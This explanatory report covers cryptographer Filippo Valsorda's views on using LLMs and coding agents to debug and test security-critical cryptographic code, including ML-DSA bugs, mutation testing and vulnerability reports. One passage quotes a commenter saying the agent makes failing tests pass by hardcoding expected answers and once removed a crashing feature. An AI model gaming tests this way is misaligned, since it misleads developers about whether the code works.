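# Filippo Valsorda's views on using LLMs for security-critical software

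## Who Filippo Valsorda is and what the record contains

Filippo Valsorda is a cryptography engineer who maintains the cryptography packages of Go, a programming language that began at Google, and writes the newsletter *Cryptography Dispatches*. Since 2025 he has also written occasionally about large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on text that can read and write prose and code. He mostly wrote about them in connection with practical work, such as when he let an LLM look for a bug or wanted to know whether a set of tests was any good. In 2026 he also wrote about how LLMs had affected vulnerability reports, the messages people send a project's maintainers about possible security flaws. His writing on LLMs consists of five dated items and some short posts on social media.

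### Career

Valsorda worked on the cryptography team at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for websites, until 2017. He then led cryptography and security on Google's Go team until 2022, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographer Announces $12K Bounty to Find the Lost Seeds*. Two of his tools have users well outside the Go world: age, which encrypts files, and mkcert, which creates certificates so developers can run encrypted websites on their own machines.

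After leaving Google, Valsorda kept maintaining Go's cryptography but changed how he was paid. The programmer Simon Willison has followed this change from the start in *8 posts tagged “filippo-valsorda”*. In February 2023, Valsorda announced that he was a full-time independent maintainer with six client companies, earning a sum "equivalent to my Google total compensation package". The clients pay a retainer for steady maintenance of software they depend on and the chance to ask its author questions.

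In July 2024 Valsorda turned the arrangement into a firm, Geomys, which started with him, two associate maintainers and an administrative director. Geomys sometimes steps in when a security-related Go project loses its maintainers, as it did with bluemonday, a library that cleans untrusted HTML. In October 2025 Valsorda announced draft standards for the firm's work, including how its maintainers handle vulnerabilities and secure their accounts.

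### Why mistakes in this code are costly

Most programmers never write cryptography and instead call a library that somebody else wrote. In Go, that library comes with the language, so a fault in it can reach any program that uses the faulty function. The algorithms are also widely used. For example, P-256 and P-384 are two of the elliptic curves that the US standards body NIST published in 2000. Valsorda noted in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* that they underlie certificates that secure much of the web.

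Wide use matters more because the faults are often hard to see. Digital signatures are a good example of why, since most of what Valsorda has written about LLMs concerns signature code. A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. The holder signs the message with a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Verification takes the message, the signature and the public key, and returns yes or no. ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, is a signature algorithm designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Valsorda has written a full implementation of it in Go and a verifier in Python.

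If a verifier rejects good signatures, as the Go version did in October 2025, everything that depends on it stops working and somebody notices at once. If it accepts bad signatures, the first person to notice may be a forger, because honest users still get the right answer.

Programmers ordinarily guard against mistakes with test vectors, which are published inputs paired with their correct outputs. They run the new code on each input and compare the results. This requires the algorithm to give the same output every time, which is difficult when it uses random numbers. Valsorda has argued that protocols should take their randomness as an explicit input so that people can test them. Good collections of vectors also include signatures that a verifier must reject, but they catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for.

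Valsorda's *Production ML-DSA Verification in 350 Lines of Python* describes a gap in mutation testing, in which a programmer deliberately adds bugs to code to see whether the tests fail. If the programmer forgot a check that the algorithm requires, there is no line of code to break, so mutation testing can't reveal the omission. For example, ML-DSA verification must check that certain numbers in the signature are small enough, a limit that is part of what makes forgery hard. Honest signatures always satisfy it, so a verifier without the check would pass every test built from them. Valsorda therefore wrote a second implementation from scratch, deliberately broke it, and ran the resulting tests on the first. He chose Python partly because it is so different from Go, which makes it less likely that both versions share a mistake.

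Other people's yardsticks can be wrong too. In November 2025 Valsorda listed what he had come across while implementing ML-DSA in Go:

- some of NIST's own test vectors were broken
- Wycheproof, a shared collection of test vectors for cryptographic code, had gaps in its coverage
- libcrux, a library written in the language Rust, had a bug even though it was formally verified, meaning that its developers had proved mathematically that the code does what its specification requires

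Valsorda ran into the libcrux bug while using the library to generate a test vector of 60 million iterations. The library gave incorrect output on a machine running Alpine Linux with an Ampere Altra processor. Someone who had tried it only on an ordinary laptop might never have seen the bug.

Comparing outputs also cannot reveal timing leaks. Code can compute the right answer but take slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, and an attacker who measures the time learns something about the key. Programmers therefore write constant-time code, whose running time does not depend on secret values. This is difficult in some languages, including Python. According to its package page, the Python verifier mldsa-py offers no signing or key generation for this reason. Verifying a signature involves no secrets, so it does not have this problem.

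Verified Garbage (2026), the announcement of an experimental cryptography library that LLMs wrote, explains that assembly language is fast but hard to review, while high-level languages prevent some common errors but make it harder to guarantee constant-time code. The library's developers think such trade-offs are why people so heavily discourage writing new cryptography libraries.

Designers can protect programmers from some of their own mistakes. *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (2026) cites X25519, an older method for two parties to agree on a shared key, which protects programmers who leave out certain input checks. In *A Cryptographic Near Miss*, by contrast, Valsorda used a fault in scalar multiplication, the central operation of elliptic-curve cryptography, as a case study of how unsafe interfaces and undocumented assumptions turn into vulnerabilities over time.

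### From an LLM to a coding agent

An LLM by itself takes in text and produces text. Someone with a bug can paste in the code and get back a suggestion, which they then have to try out. A coding agent is an LLM with tools that let it read a project's files, run commands and tests, and edit the code, so it can try out changes itself. It works in a loop, running a test, reading the failure, forming a guess, changing something and running the test again. The agent Valsorda has written about is Claude Code, made by Anthropic.

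This arrangement works much better for some of the mistakes described above than for others. If a signature doesn't match its test vector, the agent can use the mismatch to guide its work and confirm the fix. A forgotten check produces no such mismatch. Valsorda's first published experience with an agent involved bugs that made tests fail, so it is mainly evidence about bugs of that kind.

### The statements, in order

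- **10 April 2025.** Valsorda released llm-fragments-go, a plugin that feeds the documentation of a Go package to an LLM, for a command-line tool that Willison had written.
- **1 November 2025.** Valsorda, in *Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography*, reported that the agent had found three out of three bugs in his new Go implementation of ML-DSA.
- **June 2026.** Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argued that such reports have lost their claim to special treatment now that maintainers and attackers alike can search for flaws with an LLM.
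- **Between June and mid-October 2026.** In the post on the Python verifier, Valsorda mentioned that Claude had helped to think up the deliberate bugs for its mutation tests.
- **16 October 2026.** Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reported that a team at Anthropic had worked out where the seeds, the starting numbers behind NIST's curves, came from, and that he had rewritten the algorithm in Go to verify the claim.

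Only the posts of November 2025 and June 2026 contain anything like an argument about LLMs. The April item is a 33-line Python program. The post on the Python verifier mentions Claude's contribution in two bracketed words. The October post is even weaker evidence, because Valsorda credits ten people at Anthropic by name but never mentions Claude or any other LLM. Anthropic credits the model in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

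This is a very small part of what Valsorda has published. The index of Valsorda's blog has more than 130 entries, on subjects from password storage to the economics of open source. Only the two posts already mentioned name Claude or LLMs in the title or summary. At the end of the first, Valsorda promised readers, "I almost never post about AI."

Valsorda seems to have expected a hostile reception to his November post. About an hour before publishing it, he wrote on the social network Bluesky that he trusted everyone would be "very normal about this, right?" Earlier that day he had complained that AI had made his community first pro-copyright and now pro-defamation law. The post ends with a photograph of a cat, which he hoped would redeem him with people who see AI as something to hate or love more than as a tool. Expecting hostility may lead him to say less about LLMs in public than he thinks,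 but that is a guess, and a preference for writing about cryptography would explain it equally well.

Valsorda also disclosed that Anthropic had given him a few months of Claude Max, a paid subscription, as part of an offer to open source maintainers. He said the company neither asked him to write about Claude Code nor suggested it. The gift is a reason to look at other people's results as well as his, though it is small next to his income from Geomys. The clients he named in that post were Smallstep, Ava Labs, Teleport, Tailscale and Sentry. By June 2026 Datadog had joined the list and Smallstep was no longer on it. Neither list includes any of the companies behind the leading LLMs.

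Valsorda led the Go Security team until he left Google. He still helps maintain Go, but notes that his views on vulnerability reports are not the team's official position.

Valsorda's views on LLMs before 2025 are unknown. Searches found no remarks from before April of that year, though a talk, a podcast or a Mastodon post may well contain some. In November 2025 he wrote that he had mostly expected Claude Code to flail, and that he still lacked a good intuition for when to use AI tools. He doesn't present this as a sceptic's change of mind, and the April plugin makes it likely that he was already using LLMs with Go code by then.

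Before he announced Geomys in July 2024, Valsorda had already published a maintenance policy saying that he prefers issues to pull requests. An issue describes a problem, while a pull request is a finished code change that the maintainer has to review. He showed the same preference in 2025, when Claude Code gave him a diagnosis and a patch and he kept only the diagnosis.

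## Finding bugs in cryptographic code with a coding agent

Valsorda wrote his Go implementation of ML-DSA over four days in the last week of October 2025. By Thursday evening it produced correct signatures, but its verifier rejected them all. He was exhausted, and after looking for the cause for half an hour, he gave up until the next day. Then, on a whim, he let Claude Code try while he read his email.

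Valsorda ran Claude Code version 2.0.28 with Anthropic's Opus 4.1 model and no custom system prompt. His request contained two useful clues: that the signatures had to be right because they matched the test vector, and that a value called w1 came out differently in verification than in signing. He told the agent where the code was and how to run the tests, and added "ultrathink", a keyword that makes it reason for longer. It had a complete fix a few minutes later.

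### Rounding the same numbers twice

To sign a message with ML-DSA, the signer generates a long list of random-looking numbers, rounds them, and hashes the rounded list together with the message. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes completely if the data changes at all. The signature includes this hash. The verifier can only approximate the original numbers, using the public key and the rest of the signature. Rounding removes most of the difference, and hints in the signature correct the rest. The verifier then hashes its rounded list with the message and compares the result with the hash in the signature.

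NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* calls the signer's rounding step HighBits and the verifier's rounding with hints UseHint. A third function, w1Encode, turns the rounded list (w1) into bytes for hashing. In signing, w1Encode always follows HighBits, so Valsorda had merged the two into one function. He then reused that function in the verifier, where UseHint had already rounded the list.

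Some numbers show why no signature could pass. ML-DSA-44, the smallest of the standard's three versions, works with whole numbers from 0 to 8,380,416. HighBits divides each one by 190,464 and rounds to the nearest whole number. Suppose that one number on the list is 1,000,000:

- The signer computes 1,000,000 ÷ 190,464 ≈ 5.25, rounds it to 5 and hashes the 5.
- A correct verifier gets 5 from UseHint and hashes the 5.
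- Valsorda's verifier got 5 from UseHint, computed 5 ÷ 190,464 ≈ 0.00003, rounded it to 0 and hashed the 0.

The same thing happened to the whole list, because UseHint only produces values from 0 to 43, and any of those divided by 190,464 rounds to 0. The faulty verifier therefore hashed 1,024 zeros whatever signature it received, and its hash never matched an honest signer's. The two larger versions of ML-DSA use a different divisor, but the result is the same. The verifier that Google (2025) wrote for the Linux kernel uses the correct order, passing the output of UseHint straight to the encoding step.

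The standard's verification steps imply that this bug would also have let anyone forge signatures, though Valsorda doesn't mention this. The verifier's hash no longer depended on most of the signature. Without the secret key, a forger could have hashed the message data with the same 1,024 zeros, put that hash in a signature and set the signature's other numbers to zero, which satisfies the size limit. The bug was unlikely to reach released code, because it made the first test fail.

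According to the session log, the agent read the implementation and identified the double rounding immediately, without exploring the project first. To confirm its hypothesis, it wrote a small test that repeated half of the verification. It then changed the code and checked that the tests passed. Valsorda discarded the change and restructured the code himself, but he was sure the agent had saved him a lot of debugging.

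### Two bugs Valsorda had already fixed

Valsorda had finished writing the signing code that Monday, but its tests failed, and he spent the next couple of evenings fixing two bugs. After Claude Code's success with the verifier, he went back to the old version of the signing code and started new sessions to see whether it could find those bugs too.

In one bug, Valsorda had somehow computed the constants for 1 and −1 in Montgomery form incorrectly. Programs that do a lot of multiplication with remainders often use this form, which multiplies each number by a fixed factor, because it makes the remainders faster to compute. Google's verifier uses the factor 2³². After taking the remainder, 1 becomes 4,193,792 and −1 becomes 4,186,625, so a wrong value is hard to spot by eye. Valsorda found the bug after an hour or two of printing intermediate values and guessing.

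The symptom was that signing never finished. An ML-DSA signer normally makes several attempts, because it must throw away any candidate signature that would reveal something about the secret key. According to NIST, signing takes about four or five attempts on average, depending on the version. Valsorda told the agent that the code seemed to loop forever, "probably because it always rejects". He doesn't explain how the constants caused this, but the reason can probably be inferred from the standard. The signer multiplies part of the secret key by a list of only −1, 0 and 1, and the products should be small. With wrong values for 1 and −1, they would usually be huge, and every candidate would exceed the size limit.

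Claude Code printed intermediate values and traced the incorrect ones back to their source, much as Valsorda had. It found and fixed the constants faster than he had. Then it stopped, although the tests were still failing because of the other bug.

That bug was a value of 32 bits where the algorithm needed 32 bytes. Valsorda had found it relatively easy to diagnose because the signature had the wrong length and only its first four bytes, or 32 bits, matched the test vector. The value he had cut short was probably the 32-byte hash at the start of an ML-DSA-44 signature. He doesn't say how long it took him to find the bug.

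Valsorda started a fresh session for this bug because he assumed that what the agent had read about the constants would only get in the way. This prompt gave the fewest clues. It said that the signatures didn't match a known good test vector and asked the agent to find out why. The agent took a couple of wrong paths and thought for quite a bit longer, but it found the bug. Valsorda had expected it to fail. He guesses that the "easier" bug was harder for Claude because the failing tests printed large, random-looking outputs, which may not have suited the model's attention.

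### How much three trials can show

Valsorda called the result "three out of three one-shot debugging hits with no help". The sample is small, and an agent that finds only half of such bugs would still find all three one time in eight. The bugs also came from one expert's work on one package in one week.

"No help" is a slight overstatement. The remark about w1 pointed the agent to the part of the verifier that was wrong, and the remark about rejections pointed it to the signing loop. Valsorda also helped by starting a fresh session, knowing that there were two unrelated bugs. Someone who didn't know that would have seen the agent fix something and stop with the tests still failing. They might have started again, or they might have spent the evening looking for a mistake in the new constants.

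Another possible weakness of the replays is that an agent working on an old version of a project can sometimes find the later fix in the project's history, as a commenter named Thorrez warned on Hacker News. Valsorda doesn't say whether he ruled this out. His description of the agent chasing incorrect values and taking wrong paths makes it less likely, since an agent that had read the fix wouldn't have needed to do either. The verifier bug doesn't have this weakness because no fix existed yet.

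All three bugs also caused the same test to fail every time. nmadden called such bugs "absolutely the easiest class", and majormajor had found LLMs quite good at bugs in algorithms but a lot less good at concurrency bugs, which depend on the relative timing of parts of a program that run at the same time. Valsorda writes that a well-scoped problem with failing tests might have looked like an obvious task for an LLM to somebody with more experience of these tools, but he was surprised that it worked on low-level code for a complex and fairly new algorithm.

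ML-DSA wasn't entirely new, though. It is based on an earlier design called Dilithium, whose specifications were public by 2020. Opus 4.1 may have seen other implementations of it during training. If so, Valsorda's results are weaker evidence of how well an agent would do on an algorithm with no public code.

Publication bias is also possible, since Valsorda tried the agent on a whim and would probably have had no reason to write about it if it had failed. He disclosed that his Claude Max subscription was free, and joked that it might be "a ploy to get me hooked" so that he would pay once it ran out, or that Anthropic might have hoped for a post like his. He sensibly ran two more trials after a lucky first success, and reported where the agent gave up and went wrong as well as where it succeeded. Evidence from others in the thread is weaker. zcw100 reported finding a number of bugs in RELIC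 and MCL, two cryptography libraries, with an LLM's help, but gave no details.

Opus 4.1 is now an old model, so its difficulties are weak evidence of what agents can do today. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack, found by the later Claude model Mythos, on HAWK, one of nine remaining candidates in a NIST search for additional signature schemes. According to *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, HAWK's keys would have to double in size to be as secure as before. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack extends well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Breaking a design is a different task from finding a bug in code, but a model that can do it would probably not take long to find a value of the wrong length.

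### Why Valsorda thinks this use needs no trust

Valsorda's most general claim is that when an LLM's job is only to locate a bug, "there is no need to trust the LLM or review its output". He gives the reason in half a sentence: the agent saves him an hour or two by pointing to the bug, and he then reasons about it and fixes it. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. A programmer who knows the code can quickly check whether a reported bug is real.
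2. A failed search costs little, because the agent works while the programmer does something else.
3. The programmer writes the fix, so no code from the LLM ends up in the library.

Only the last of these is explicit in the post.

Checking a diagnosis can be quick. Once somebody has pointed out the double rounding, for example, Valsorda only needs to look at two functions to see that both round. He still has to think about the diagnosis, so "no need to review" can't mean that he accepts whatever the agent tells him. But he avoids the much slower work of reading unfamiliar cryptographic code line by line for subtle mistakes.

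Passing tests would not be a safe substitute for that thinking. nikanj complained that Claude often makes a failing test pass by writing the expected answer into the code, and that it had recently stopped a crash by removing the feature that crashed. A programmer who understands the diagnosis before changing anything won't mistake such changes for fixes.

The agent's fix included a new function, and cluckindan objected that the post gave dangerous advice for cryptography. But as thadt replied, Valsorda threw that fix away and wrote the code he would have written anyway.

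The weakest premise is that a failed search wastes little time. This holds if the search ends with no answer, but an agent can also give a wrong answer that sounds right. spacechild1 asked an LLM about a strange error trace and got a reasonable explanation. spacechild1 spent one to two hours on it before discovering that it was a red herring, and would never have looked there without the LLM.

Willison, who comments on Hacker News as simonw, estimated that the agent correctly identifies the cause of a bug about 80% of the time, and that he loses a minute or two when it doesn't. At that rate, the agent saves time overall unless a wrong lead wastes at least four times as much time as a right one saves. dns_snek, who asks an LLM only when already stumped, finds it very prone to false positives. The two accounts are compatible, since an agent given only the hardest bugs should be wrong more often.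 Valsorda turned to the agent after half an hour, with a failing test that could quickly expose many wrong explanations.

Valsorda's argument also covers only the agent's answers, not what it does on the computer while looking for them. The commenter imiric refuses to let these tools run any commands because of security and privacy concerns, and because undoing a deleted file or a damaged repository is much harder than restarting a chat. Another commenter suggested running the agent in a container or virtual machine, which limits that damage. Valsorda doesn't mention whether he did so.

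Finally, the argument depends on having someone who can judge the diagnosis. imiric thought these tools most useful to people who are already experts, "such as Filippo", because others can't easily tell a confident mistake from a correct answer. This seems right, and it is consistent with Valsorda's own case, since he had written every line of the code the agent was searching.

### Replies from sceptics

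Valsorda offered his experience as "a fantastic case study for anyone who's still skeptical" about whether AI tools are useful. Willison went further the same day, suggesting that hunting for bugs could be a good first use of coding agents for people who would never let an LLM write code for them. On Hacker News he said this might get around the worries that using an LLM feels like cheating, rips off the people whose code trained the model, and takes away the most enjoyable part of the job. Valsorda (FiloSottile on Hacker News) did not take part in the first day of the discussion.

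Some sceptics accepted that the tool had worked. pron called Valsorda's experience a perfect use case, since Valsorda had put in very little effort and would have lost nothing if it had failed. But pron rarely encounters such bugs, so finding them faster wouldn't reduce pron's workload often or by much. lxgr, by contrast, had used an LLM to find several production bugs in about two weeks, each of which would otherwise have taken at least a few hours of concentration. Valsorda probably benefits more than most, because implementing a new algorithm against test vectors keeps producing this sort of bug. He said he had saved an hour or two and did not estimate the effect on his overall productivity.

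ulrikrasmussen disagreed that writing code is the enjoyable part, and finds tracking down obscure bugs among the most rewarding tasks in software development, as well as the way to learn how a system works and to recognise similar mistakes later. A programmer who leaves this work to an LLM may end up needing one to judge their own code.

David Anderson has a similar worry in *Some thoughts on LLM coding*, an essay for first-time users of coding agents. The essay is mostly about letting agents write code and isn't a reply to Valsorda. Anderson argues that skills fade without practice, and quotes research by Anthropic which found that using AI impairs "conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities". He has reservations about the study's design but says the finding matches what he has seen in heavy users around him. If the effect is real, it is a problem for Valsorda's argument,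 because programmers need those abilities to check a diagnosis. Trying for half an hour before turning to the agent, as Valsorda did, preserves some of the practice.

Anderson also compares using LLMs to gambling. They sometimes do surprisingly well and sometimes fail badly, with no pattern that users can learn. Such unpredictable rewards are known to be addictive, and restricting an agent to finding bugs doesn't remove that risk.

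Valsorda's argument doesn't address the ethical objection about training data. When Willison suggested that bug-hunting needn't feel like ripping people off, NoraCodes replied that it still is, because the model depends on huge amounts of code that its makers had no right to treat as public property. Willison answered that many people judge a model by its use. They might accept one trained on other people's photos if it described images to people with visual impairments, but object if it competed with the photographers. He added that many people were content for Google to copy the web to build a search engine. martin-t rejected the comparison because search engines send visitors to the sites they copy, while LLMs reuse people's work without credit or payment. Anyone who holds this view has the same reason to avoid a model whether it finds bugs or writes code.

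## Writing and testing code with an LLM

Claude Code wrote a patch for each of the three ML-DSA bugs, and Valsorda kept none of them. But an LLM can also write code that is not meant to ship, such as short example programs or deliberate bugs to check how good a set of tests is. Valsorda has written about both uses, and he is much stricter about code that goes into a library.

### The discarded patches

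Only the patch for the verifier could have ended up in the library, because Valsorda had already fixed the other two bugs by hand. He called that patch "mediocre" without saying why, but his own solution suggests a reason.

To fix the double rounding, Valsorda changed the encoding function, w1Encode, to take rounded numbers, and he gave those numbers their own type. A Go program won't compile if it passes a value of the wrong type to a function. In the old design, rounded and unrounded numbers apparently had the same type, so the code compiled despite the double rounding. With separate types, rounding twice should cause a compile error.

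Valsorda's other reasons for the change were that the new code is clearer and that it avoids converting the rounded numbers into Montgomery form and back.

A patch can pass every test without any of these benefits. For example, it could add a second encoding function that skips the rounding and use that one in the verifier. The verifier's answers would then be correct, but the library would have two very similar functions that accept the same numbers, and the next person to edit the code might choose the wrong one. Tests would catch that mistake immediately, but they might not catch one that made a verifier accept inputs it should reject.

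The agent's patch for the value that was 32 bits instead of 32 bytes had a smaller fault. It corrected the length of a list of bytes but not its capacity, which is how many bytes the list can hold before Go has to move it to a larger block of memory. Go does this automatically when a program adds to a full list, so the mistake probably slowed the program slightly and had no effect on the signature. A test that only compares signatures wouldn't detect it.

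Valsorda wasn't bothered, since he expects to "usually want to throw away the fix" and write his own. The episode is weak evidence of how well Claude could have written the code, because he had asked only for the cause of two of the three bugs and never asked for a redesign.

### Rules for contributors

Valsorda treats patches from people in much the same way. In *My Maintenance Policy*, he tells contributors to expect him to reimplement their pull requests rather than merge them, because he will have to maintain the code and cryptography needs unusually careful review. Contributors also tend to write for their own circumstances, while he has to think of everyone else who uses the project. He makes exceptions for short changes and for things he isn't well equipped to write himself, such as support for an unfamiliar operating system.

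The policy dates from 2024 and doesn't mention AI, so any connection with the discarded patches is an inference. Still, the policy makes it less likely that Valsorda discarded them because he particularly distrusts LLMs. He welcomes a pull request "as a way to demonstrate an issue", which is roughly how he used the agent's patch for the verifier.

The October 2025 draft of Geomys's Standard of Care requires maintainers to review all the code that others provide to their projects, a requirement that "extends to any code generated with LLMs". This could mean code generated by outsiders, by the maintainers themselves, or both. In any case, the rule allows LLM-written code as long as somebody reviews it.

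The draft covers projects including Go's cryptography packages, age, and mkcert. It exempts personal projects, including everything in mostly-harmless, Valsorda's repository of small programs.

In his next post, Valsorda wrote that there was no need to review Claude's output. This is consistent with the review rule, because none of that output went into the library.

### Example programs

llm-fragments-go, the plugin from April 2025, helps an LLM write programs that use a particular Go package. Willison (2025), in *llm-fragments-go*, gives a sample prompt. It names version 0.23.0 of `sumdb/note`, a package for signing short texts, and asks for "a single file command" that generates a key, prints the part needed for verification, signs an example message and prints the result.

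The plugin runs three Go commands in a temporary directory to create an empty project, download the requested version of the package and print all its documentation. It then sends the documentation to the LLM with the request. This should help with packages that have changed since the model was trained, or that are so obscure that the model would otherwise guess their function names.

The sample prompt involves signatures, but the LLM only has to call functions that Go's developers have already written and tested, rather than implement a signature algorithm. Many mistakes in such a program show up when it fails to compile or prints the wrong thing. Anyone who wanted to use the program with real keys would still have to check what it does with them.

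The plugin seems to have been a small experiment. Its PyPI page, *llm fragments go*, lists 0.1 as the current version and has no project description. It is also unclear from the sample prompt how Valsorda used the programs he got this way, or whether he kept any.

### Inventing bugs to test the tests

Valsorda writes in *Go Assembly Mutation Testing* that Go's cryptography developers often spend far more time on testing than on implementation. They therefore need to know how good their tests are. Code coverage, a common measure, records which parts of a program run during the tests, but it can be misleading for constant-time code.

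A simple example is subtraction modulo 7, where every result must be between 0 and 6. The result of 5 − 3 is 2, which is in range, but 3 − 5 is −2, so the program has to add 7 to get 5. Constant-time code can't skip the addition when it isn't needed, because then the running time would depend on the numbers. It always computes both the plain difference and the difference plus 7, then selects the right one.

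Suppose the only test is 5 − 3 = 2. Every line runs, so coverage is perfect, but the program discards the result of the addition, so nothing checks it. A mutation test could change the program so that it always selects the plain difference. The test still passes, which shows that it doesn't check the addition. If the programmer adds the test 3 − 5 = 5, the altered program returns −2 and fails. Programmers say that the new test "kills" the mutation.

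In 2017, a colleague of Valsorda's at Cloudflare found a certificate that Go wrongly rejected because of a bug in subtraction for the P-256 curve. The bug involved a carry, like the 1 carried when adding by hand, that random inputs produced only about once in four billion tries. Valsorda and Sean Devlin worked out how to use the bug to recover secret keys. Years later, Valsorda built a prototype that automatically mutates Go's assembly code. When he tried it on the P-256 code for another type of processor, it found untested instructions in that code's subtraction function too.

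That prototype doesn't need an LLM. It can replace each instruction that depends on a carry with one that behaves as if the carry were always or never there. For the Python ML-DSA verifier, however, somebody had to think of plausible mistakes. Valsorda reports that the tests kill every mutation "I (and Claude) could think of". He considers this more important than their 96% branch coverage, the share of the code's possible paths that the tests follow. The instructions in *mldsa-py* show how to run the tests against a stored set of mutations with muzoo, another of his tools.

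This seems a good job for an LLM, because bad suggestions do little harm. The mutations never become part of the released verifier. If the tests kill a mutation, Valsorda has lost a few seconds of computing time. If it survives, he can examine it and either add a test or conclude that it doesn't change what the program does.

A long list of mutations that the tests caught could create too much confidence, since Valsorda and Claude may both have overlooked the same kind of mistake. He doesn't say how many mutations Claude suggested, or whether any exposed a gap he had missed.

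### A second implementation

Valsorda started the Python verifier to check "the tests of the tests" of his Go version. The size limit on the numbers in a signature shows how this can work. In ML-DSA-44, a verifier must reject a signature if any of 1,024 numbers is 130,994 or more away from zero, although the signature format has room for numbers up to 131,072. Suppose that the Go version lacked this check:

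1. Valsorda writes the Python version from scratch and includes the check.
2. He removes the check as a mutation. The tests still pass, because all their signatures respect the limit.
3. He adds a signature that exceeds the limit but is otherwise valid. He can make one with a signer that he has altered to ignore the limit.
4. He runs the new test on the Go version, which wrongly accepts the signature.

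This is a hypothetical case, and Valsorda doesn't say whether the exercise found any missing checks in the Go code.

A weakness of this method is that the same person wrote both versions, so he could misread the standard the same way twice, even when writing in a different language. Valsorda also ran the Wycheproof test vectors, which offer some protection because other people contribute to them. An LLM might have been useful as a second reader of the standard, but Valsorda doesn't say whether one wrote any of the verifier.

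The verifier is small enough to read in full, with 350 lines of code, of which 80 do the verification. It performs 230 ML-DSA-44 verifications per second, about 60 times slower than Go. Valsorda thinks that speed is decent, and he published the verifier for real use, partly for applications that can't include compiled C code.

A signer could pass every test and still leak its secret key through timing. Verification involves no secrets, so tests are more informative for a verifier.

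### Checking the answer to the NIST seeds

In October 2026 Valsorda had to check a result that an LLM had found. Three years earlier he had offered $12,288 to anyone who could explain the seeds of the NIST curves. The usual story was that Jerry Solinas of the US National Security Agency (NSA) had made them by hashing a joke sentence, which he later forgot. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning this theory, and that Claude solved it in less than 30 minutes.

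In the method Valsorda describes, a program starts an ordinary random number generator, drand48, with the current time in seconds. It takes 20 bytes at a time as a possible seed and rejects those that don't give a valid curve. With the time set to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed of P-256. Valsorda wrote his own version in Go "to verify the claim", and would presumably have done the same for anyone else's answer.

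Matching the published seeds is practically conclusive evidence that the method is right, whoever found it. The seeds came from starting times in 1997 and 1998, which contain about 63 million seconds. Even with 7,000 candidates for each second, there would be fewer than a trillion candidates, while a 20-byte seed has about 10⁴⁸ possible values. The chance of matching even one published seed by accident is therefore negligible, and Valsorda's program reproduces the seeds of P-192, P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521.

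His program also showed that about half of the seeds that seem valid were never published. The explanation does not account for this, and neither Valsorda nor the team at Anthropic could find the reason. He suggests that the original program may have had a bug or used the same random numbers for something else in between.

This gap doesn't change his conclusion about security. Even if the NSA had chosen the starting time freely, it would have had far too few options to target a small class of weak curves. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over Curve25519, a popular competing design.

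### The tools Valsorda would like

In the November 2025 post, Valsorda wished for ways to use LLMs that "didn't look like chat or autocomplete" or a request for a finished pull request. He imagined an agent that starts looking for the cause whenever tests fail and notifies the programmer only if it finds the cause before they do. He illustrated the idea with Clippy, the paperclip from Microsoft Office, explaining the double rounding in his verifier.

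Such a tool would suit the way he works. He admitted he lacked a good intuition for when to use AI, and with this tool he wouldn't have to decide. It would also give him a diagnosis instead of a patch he would probably throw away.

The difficult part is deciding when the agent has found the cause. In the session about the wrong constants, its diagnosis was correct, but the tests kept failing because of the second bug. A tool that waited for the tests to pass would not have reported that diagnosis, while one that reported every plausible explanation would interrupt programmers with wrong ones. Valsorda already complains in his maintenance policy about security scanners that disturb people with false positives.

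## Why Valsorda says vulnerability reports are no longer special

Valsorda thinks open source maintainers stay sane by treating every issue, pull request and piece of feedback as a present, which they can accept, ignore or use in part. For years, while he led the Go Security team, he told new members that vulnerability reports were an exception. In June 2026 he wrote that the reasons for the exception no longer applied, because LLMs could now find the flaws.

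### The old bargain

Someone who reports a vulnerability is offering the maintainers help, whereas someone who requests a feature is asking them for work. The reporter tells the maintainers about a flaw they may not know of, and keeps it secret so that they can release a fix before attackers have an exploit, a working method of attack. In return, the maintainers owed the reporter a quick reply, an investigation, progress updates and eventually public credit. This arrangement is called coordinated disclosure, and the period of secrecy is called an embargo.

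Valsorda says the debt came from the maintainers' responsibility to their users. Reports were special because the researchers' knowledge and silence kept users safe, not because of who the researchers were. He thought a project that ignored a report should be ashamed, because it had shown that it didn't care about its users' security.

Researchers who reported flaws in good faith used to risk legal threats or prosecution, and part of the bargain was a promise, sometimes unspoken, to leave them alone. Valsorda thinks researchers no longer have to fear this in open source, so that promise matters little to his argument.

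### What changed in 2026

Valsorda's first premise is that LLMs "are as good as almost any security researcher". His second is that anyone can run them, including maintainers and attackers. In a footnote, he qualified "anyone" with "sort of" and predicted that open models, which people can download and run themselves, would catch up in one to three months.

If both premises are true, maintainers can use an LLM to get a list of possible flaws whenever they like, instead of waiting for a stranger to report one. The hard part is then triage, deciding which of them are real and matter. Valsorda thinks outside researchers can't help much with this unless the maintainers already trust them. He also estimates that an LLM's output and a project's security inbox contain about the same proportion of useful material. If one item in five were real in both, for example, a maintainer who checked 20 items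 from either would find about four real flaws, and so would have no reason to give the inbox priority.

Keeping a vulnerability secret also becomes less valuable, because attackers don't need to wait for a public announcement if their own LLMs can find the same flaw. Valsorda adds that attackers probably have the same trouble with triage as defenders.

He concludes that the job is now triage, fast fixes and prevention, which would include work such as his mutation testing. He also supposes that everyone should figure out how to run LLM analysis in continuous integration, the automatic checks that run when a project's code changes. An LLM could then catch a flaw before it reached users.

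Valsorda found this conclusion uncomfortable. A few days before he published it, he had argued at a Geomys retreat that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was going too far by suspending vulnerability reports for a month. It felt "viscerally wrong to drop a security report on the floor". By the time he wrote the post, he could no longer argue that handling such reports was the best way to spend time protecting users, but he didn't recommend that other projects copy curl.

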